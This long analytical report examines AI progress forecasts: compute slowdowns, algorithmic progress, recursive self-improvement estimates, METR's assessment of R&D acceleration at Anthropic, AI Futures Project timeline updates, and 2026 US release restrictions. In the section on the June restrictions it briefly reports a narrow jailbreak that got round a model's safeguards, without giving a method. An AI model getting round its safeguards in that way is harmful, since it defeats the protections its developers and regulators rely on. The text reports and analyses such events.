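They disagree about the research input. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use experimental compute alone, so when compute slows, algorithmic progress must slow with it.

Davidson's model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) includes AI systems that do research. He estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this advance requires 10,000 times as much effective compute in the largest training run, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He also splits training compute into computing per dollar and dollars spent.

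In the model, AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks, as the largest training run grows. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes separate production functions for the general economy, hardware research and software research, each of which combines capital, human labour and effective compute. In software research, the compute available for experiments plays the role of capital.

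If AI takes over half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles their output. With a very large supply of AI labour, total research output could rise up to eightfold in Davidson's best-guess version. He forecasts that the transition would take about 12 years if only human investment drives it, but about five if AI helps. Slower chip purchases would still delay it, but better software would recover some of the lost time by letting existing chips do more research. The mechanism is more useful today than the dates, because Davidson chose his numbers in 2023, when companies spent far less on AI.

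Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, measures the research input in dollars. In this model, AI speeds up its own development only by automating ordinary work, which raises economic output, and some of that output pays for chips and research. The model does not include AI doing research itself. Software progress also slows as it approaches a ceiling, which the user can set.

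A chip shortage delays capabilities less in GATE because research budgets can keep growing and better software makes every installed chip more productive. GATE assumes that about 30% of compute wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, the effective compute of the remaining stock would still grow about 2.5-fold a year, even if nobody bought another chip. This is probably too optimistic, since researchers with plenty of money but no spare chips would struggle to test their ideas.

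The 16-hour example shows how much the choice of input matters. In the table below, training compute at first grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer from METR's data (their range is about twofold to 37-fold). Compute growth then slows to twofold a year. The figures are simple calculations, rounded to half a month, not output from Davidson's model or GATE.

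| What happens to algorithms | Months to reach 167 hours without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their progress depends on compute alone | 13.5 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Human researchers also contribute | 13.5 | 24.5 | 11 |
| They keep improving 3.5-fold a year | 13.5 | 18.5 | 5 |
| AI researchers raise this to sevenfold a year | 10.5 | 13.5 | 3 |

The delay shrinks by more than half if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on the growth of compute. In the last row, the month-long horizon arrives when it would have with neither the slowdown nor the AI researchers, so in that sense AI research fully makes up for the missing chips. The slowdown still causes a three-month delay, because the same AI researchers would have reached that horizon sooner with more chips.

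### Whether AI researchers can do without more experiments

The last row assumes that AI researchers can keep up their pace while running fewer experiments. Sceptics argue that machine learning is an empirical field, so a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would mostly be waiting to test their ideas.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input, here research labour, can replace another, here compute. If σ is above 1, extra research labour can make up for missing compute; if it is below 1, compute eventually becomes a bottleneck, however many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the wages, headcounts and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so the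 paper could examine how far the companies shifted towards it.

They got two opposite answers. When they counted research compute directly, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The data are too limited to show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and, for lack of better figures, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it holds the number of large experiments constant.

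Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that research labour could substitute for computing power. If AI research resembled American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7, unlimited research labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold with today's chips, a limit he finds implausibly low. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, an experiment at a given level of ability needs half the compute, so researchers can run twice as many. The number of experiments the world can run at nearly the largest scale has fallen over the past decade, because the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

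That last argument is his best, but it shows only that companies managed with fewer large experiments while their total research compute was growing quickly, not what would happen if total compute stopped growing. Davidson himself thinks compute could become a bottleneck after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He puts the chance of a *software intelligence explosion* at 10% to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

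Compensating for a slowdown requires much less algorithmic progress than such an explosion. In the table, AI only has to raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3.5-fold to sevenfold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software alone would compress more than three years of recent progress into less than one. That would outweigh any slowdown in compute considered here, but it would come too late to help with milestones that must come before research is automated.

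Whether AI progress can sustain itself also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that feedback from automated research could overcome these diminishing returns. If AI labour could fully replace compute, this would require a return to research (λ/β) above 1, and the estimate is just below that, at 0.95. However, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find that accounting for the need for compute cuts the effective return about threefold, to far below the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* studies in more detail how AI replaces human researchers, but it deliberately leaves out limits on compute, so it cannot resolve this disagreement.

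*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for accelerating progress that doesn't require knowing σ. The test multiplies three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort increases with more capable AI, and how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in compute or staff. If it is below 1, the feedback speeds up progress but cannot sustain the acceleration.

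The middle quantity is the hardest to measure, so the authors calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to reach a strength of 1. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which gives a strength of roughly 9/15, or 0.6. They call this a rough calculation and think the effect has been growing. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four times. These are people's own estimates of their productivity at work, which is not the same as the pace of research.

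In the proportional model, halving the growth of all other inputs eventually halves the rate of progress, even though AI does some of the research, as long as the loop's strength stays constant and below 1. But progress takes longer to slow down, because existing AI systems continue to improve algorithms. At a strength of 0.6, the adjustment takes 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as long as with no loop. AI research can therefore shorten the delay for milestones a year or two away without changing the long-run result. Compute would no longer limit progress only if the loop strengthened to 1 or more.

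### What later measurements imply

The proportional model starts from a seven-month doubling time, but the time horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 have doubled about twice as fast. By the model's formula, compute growth should have doubled as well, from about fourfold to sixteenfold a year. The compute and spending figures show nothing close to that increase. Chips alone are also unlikely to explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026.

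So the time horizon has not simply followed compute. Newer methods may get a longer time horizon out of each doubling of effective compute, in which case γ, one of the two quantities the formula assumes are constant, has risen. Or AI systems may already be speeding up the search for better algorithms, as in Davidson's model. The faster growth could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may improve some algorithms much faster than others. Software that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as efficient, and after that progress depends on parts of the process where AI helps less.

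This evidence is consistent with the claim that less compute means slower progress, because the slowdown in OpenAI's plan begins only around 2028 and measurements from 2026 can't show how the time horizon responds to it. The faster trend does change which milestones the slowdown could delay. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would grow from 16 hours at the end of 2026 to one month in early 2028, about when compute growth starts to slow. The four-year delay projected for the one-month milestone would then almost disappear. Tasks that take people years, or that require near-perfect reliability, would still be out of reach when the slowdown begins.

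## What current timeline forecasts assume about money and restraint

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that puts a date on each step towards superhuman AI. In November 2026, its forecasters moved their expected date for AI that can replace human AI researchers to 2027. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and their model estimates capability partly from what AI companies earn.

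The group forecasts three milestones. An *automated coder* is AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is, roughly, AI that the company would rather keep than all its human researchers. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

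The model simulates how chips and human researchers increase effective compute. AI systems add to this growth as they take over coding and get better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the forecasters call *research taste*. An automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. Nobody knows that level, so the forecasters infer it from something they can observe today, which they call an anchor. Each forecaster chooses a range for every uncertain number, and the model is run many times across these ranges to produce a probability for each date.

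The first basis for these forecasts was METR's time horizon. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

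By August, the forecasters were unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two anchors. They prefer the *coding speed-up*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. If the part of the speed-up that comes from AI doubles at a constant rate, then

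months until an automated coder = d × log₂[(U\* − 1) ÷ (U − 1)],

where U is today's speed-up, U\* the speed-up an automated coder would give, and d the number of months in which U − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for U, 20 for U\* and five months for d. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028.

Estimates of U range widely. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. This means U − 1 doubled every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. With U\* still at 20, the formula gives dates two years apart for these values.

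| Speed-up in August 2026 | Automated coder if U − 1 doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the sample size, the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. Kokotajlo replies to this kind of objection that exaggeration distorts the estimated level of the benefit more than its trend. If staff always overstate the benefit by the same proportion, the doubling time is still correct, but the forecast date is wrong because it also depends on the level.

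### Revenue as a measure of capability

The third anchor is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The forecasters compare it with the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = starting revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15).

Each point therefore adds about 17%. They guess how much the leading company would earn when it first had an automated coder, and use the curve to find the capability needed. Because they use capability instead of calendar dates, they can include a slowdown in data-centre construction, which would delay the points and the revenue together.

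In August, the index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, a rate Anthropic had kept up for several years. The forecasters expect growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold. To illustrate the effect on the date, suppose an automated coder arrives when the leading company's revenue reaches $1 trillion a year, an invented figure. Starting from its October run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would reach that level in 13 months at tenfold growth, 15.5 months at sevenfold and 19 months at fivefold. Its third-quarter growth of 47% amounts to about 4.7-fold a year, slightly below the forecasters' range.

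Revenue also depends on competition, so it is an imperfect measure of capability. If several companies sell equally good models, they have to cut prices, and customers keep most of the benefit. Suppose a price war halved revenue at every level of capability. The formula would then understate capability by 4.5 points and predict the arrival of an automated coder about 3.6 months too late. The error would be the same if the leading company lost half its customers to a rival. The formula can also overstate capability because, as the forecasters acknowledge, a company can earn more without a better model by raising its margins or using more of its chips to serve customers.

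Security restrictions distort revenue as an anchor, much as a price war does. A model that a company keeps for internal use brings in no sales, so revenue falls behind capability. Revenue is therefore least reliable in a year like 2026.

The August update combined the three anchors, and each forecaster then adjusted the result for what the model omits.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
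|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three anchors gave similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and coding agents drove much of the recent growth in each. The anchors' agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

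The model also relies on a forecast of how much computing power companies will buy. Halstead noted in August that nobody had updated the forecast since the previous December and that he now expected more spending, so the forecast was probably too low.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their main conclusion is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes this conclusion at length.

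The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for an earlier set of models, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

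METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, but thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much.

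Outsiders can check only some of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic was allowed to remove anything that was not already public. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains METR's top-level conclusions and a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see the benchmark trend but have to take much of the explanation for it on trust.

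Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made a given cut to protect its profits or to protect the public by not helping other developers speed up.

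According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, even though fast progress might have been good news for a company about to sell shares. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

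### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's figures that AI's own contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. This multiple is the *AI-driven acceleration*. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7, which makes the multiple about 1.7. The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.6.

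Making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, researchers also need compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If that share is right, algorithms would now have to improve roughly twice as fast as before to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

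Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, the August model put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Either the model was wrong, METR's estimate is too high, or something improbable happened.

How far a forecaster should move depends on how reliable the measurement is. In an invented example, METR would produce an estimate this high 80% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who initially gave the acceleration a 4% chance of being real should then raise that to 25%, which still leaves it less likely than not. The forecasters moved further because they concluded that their model had been wrong. That conclusion is reasonable because METR saw data that the model never used, but it also makes the model's other predictions less trustworthy.

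They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
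| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods leave out the acceleration that automated research would cause, so they may give dates that are too late. The second relies on employees' self-reports, which may make its date too early. Davidson's result holds only if better software alone can set off runaway improvement.

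The February date is the weakest because it comes only from simulations that the forecasters had considered extreme three months earlier, and those tend to have extreme inputs throughout. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required simulations to show only a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later.

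All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

The forecasters also grade their 2025 scenario against events. In April, they estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, which would put an automated coder in 2028. By August, their estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The two grades are not fully comparable because the forecasters dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the August one.

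The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while revenue was at 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. This answers only part of the objection, because revenue and data centres show how much customers and investors are willing to spend, and investors can pay for data centres years before AI can do research. The forecasters also say the research figure is low partly because they now think AI was helping less when the scenario began than they had assumed.

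In November, the research measure moved from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. Such a large change in three months suggests that the earlier estimates of AI's contribution, the new estimate, or both are poor.

The scenario was less accurate about politics. By August, its prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects and make computing power a high priority did not seem to have come true. The forecasters thought their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would think about AI, a survey measure that had hardly moved.

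### Reasons to expect a later date

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that METR's findings justify earlier forecasts, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people now treat 2027 as the normal case instead of one possibility. He thinks forecasters who changed their minds so abruptly had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. Still, if nobody slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

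METR cautions that its index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate how much AI has improved at research. METR also says progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known news site, reports that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, the AI-driven acceleration would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

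Others had already explained earlier jumps without self-improvement. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. METR's later findings count against only the second explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. If such a change in method caused most of the recent gains, progress could slow once developers have exhausted it. The technology writer Ramez Naam also reads the companies' data more sceptically than the AI Futures Project does.

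### What a forecast without a slowdown excludes

The November dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, the forecasters used a broader condition, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they had not settled on a condition, and some were already ignoring government intervention even though their documentation implied that they allowed for it. Some of the difference between their older and newer dates may therefore come from a change in the question they were answering.

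The August condition also excludes a shortage of money, but the November one, read literally, does not, since investors who lose confidence are not trying to slow AI. This difference matters little for a date in 2027, because Anthropic orders computing power so far ahead that most of what it will use that year is already under contract. Deliberate restraint can take effect within weeks, as it did when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, so both conditions exclude the influence most able to change a date this close. A six-week delay would leave most of the dates in the table in 2027. Stopping all progress for six months would move every date from July 2027 onwards into 2028.

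Public forecasting questions usually have no such condition. Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit forecasts, asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Forecasters have to allow for new laws, a market crash, voluntary pauses and a company keeping its best model secret, because each could delay the announcement. If a Metaculus date is later than the AI Futures Project's, the date alone does not show whether forecasters doubt the technology, expect restraint or both.

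The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median date much later than 2027, but its forecast is for general AI under a demanding definition. AI could outperform a company's own researchers well before it met that definition, so the two forecasts do not directly contradict each other. A shortage of money could also affect the panel's date more, because a forecast that extends well past 2030 depends on computing power that nobody has yet ordered.

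## Security rules on release and how companies adapt to them

A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown leaves out events like those of June 2026, when the US government took two Anthropic models off the market and began approving OpenAI's customers one by one. These restrictions delayed public access by weeks, and the companies lost sales. But the companies already had the models, so the restrictions delayed their internal work much less.

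### How a capability threshold limits a release

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability, for example in cyberattacks or biology, that triggers a safeguard or rule. Testers give a model tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and compare the results with the threshold. If the model exceeds it, the developer may have to train the model to refuse certain requests, supply it only to approved customers or let officials examine it.

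Temporarily restricting access to a model can improve security even if everyone eventually gets it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Attackers could use such a model to break into computers, but if defenders get it first, they can use it to fix many of the flaws before attackers have access. How long the restriction should last depends on how quickly defenders can fix them.

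President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies this idea to cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days and helps it choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

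In the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long a model may stay with those partners. If a company used all 30 days and then spent another 30 with trusted partners, the public would wait 60 days. The 30 days were a compromise. A draft from May allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

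### The restrictions of June 2026

Officials had been moving towards pre-release testing for some time. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 200 (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*).

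A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public, presenting it as a safer version of Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model. On 12 June it received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed the ban under its export powers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied. A company that could check its users' nationality might have kept serving its American customers, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need such checks.

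The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a *jailbreak*, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The company described the jailbreak as narrow, meaning that it works only in particular cases, whereas a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also wrote that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, nobody could release new ones.

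Anthropic wanted its product back, but its position also had some outside support. O'Brien reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose.

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of partners first and would approve access "customer by customer". This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 approved customers. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could again supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but Fable 5 remained offline.

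The government therefore let the more dangerous model return before the safer one. This makes some sense if officials cared most about who could use a model, because a jailbreak matters much less when only a few vetted defenders have access than when hundreds of millions of people do.

### Binding and voluntary measures

Only the Commerce directive was legally binding. The executive order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of AI models, and OpenAI received only a request.

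The request came twelve days after the Commerce Department had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two products, so OpenAI had good reason to comply. It did, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Next Web argues that secret tests and thresholds turn the voluntary review into a requirement for release in practice, because companies cannot evaluate or challenge it. A policy analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware warned that the government could use its say over early access against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already suing the government for designating it a supply-chain risk.

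Large American developers will therefore probably comply with most requests of this kind. The duration of a request is harder to predict, because officials can extend it without changing any law.

### The order since June

Officials finished the framework for the voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They presented it to companies on 4 August, and Fortune (2026) reports that those present agreed to it. The White House was still keeping the framework secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Five days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had released 132 pages of records after a lawsuit, but that they revealed the policy only "very partly".

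Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing unnamed sources. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are almost ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic but a delay more likely, since an earlier review could overlap with the company's own preparations.

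The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's power both to set the threshold and to judge which models exceed it. It also objects that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the tests, and accepts that this would take more time.

Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by four officials, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group will commission a study of AI risks and set up a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so a forecast for 2027 has to allow for review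 either staying voluntary or becoming stricter.

### Release delays by model

Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was released to the public on 9 July. It also shows that Fable 5 was available again by 4 August, which sets the maximum length of its absence. The dates for the two later models in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026).

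| Model | Announced | Restriction | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then 200 from 2 June | Fable 5, a later model with more safeguards, on 9 June | 6 to 10 weeks until Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Offline from 12 June | 9 June, and again by 4 August | 14 to 53 days offline |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Offline from 12 June, then a small group from 26 June | Approved users only | 14 days offline |
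| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 approved customers | 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | A limited set of organisations first | Planned for the following days | Probably days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Restricted at first | Unclear | Unclear |

These figures don't isolate the government's effect, and the delay it caused could be shorter or longer than 13 days. OpenAI said it released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages partly because it was uncertain about the model's abilities, so it might have waited a few days anyway. But it had also been negotiating with officials before 26 June, and those talks may have postponed the announcement itself.

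The starting date matters even more for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was discussing the unreleased model's cyber risks on 7 August, 27 days before the launch, and for part of that time it held back some of its own work on Astra for safety reasons. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, so customers who want those abilities are still waiting for them.

### Delayed releases in Europe

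*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

They found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Training on personal data was the main legal obstacle, so Meta's rates may be higher because it trains on posts from its own social networks. Models that handle images, sound or video seemed to face greater barriers than those limited to text.

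The researchers count 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation. Another nine seem to have had other causes, such as too little computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Companies increasingly blame European regulation for late releases, and Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and data-protection rules among the usual explanations. GovAI finds strong evidence only for data protection. Companies' public explanations are also not fully reliable, because a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product was not ready.

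The EU has a higher rate than the UK even though their data-protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how those laws apply to AI. Language support might also explain some of it, since an English-language product can launch in the UK before it is ready for Poland.

Delays have become less common over time, and the dataset contains no public release from the first five months of 2026 that a company delayed or withheld in either market. Companies may now have better legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, or regulators may have made their expectations clearer. If clearer guidance caused the decline, even a strict rule may cause little delay once companies understand it.

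The dataset is less useful for forecasting the effects of American security rules. It measures delays relative to the United States, so a restriction that postpones a model everywhere, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, would not show up as a European delay. It also counts minor models and flagships equally. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days late, although software developers could use it from the start. If every delayed model had been 71 days late, the average delay across all releases would still be only about eight days.

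### What the EU and American states require

The EU AI Act lets companies release general-purpose models without a licence, but providers must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, which is too recent for GovAI's data to show their full effect.

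Compliance was incomplete when enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released Sol, and the missing summary does not seem to have delayed the release.

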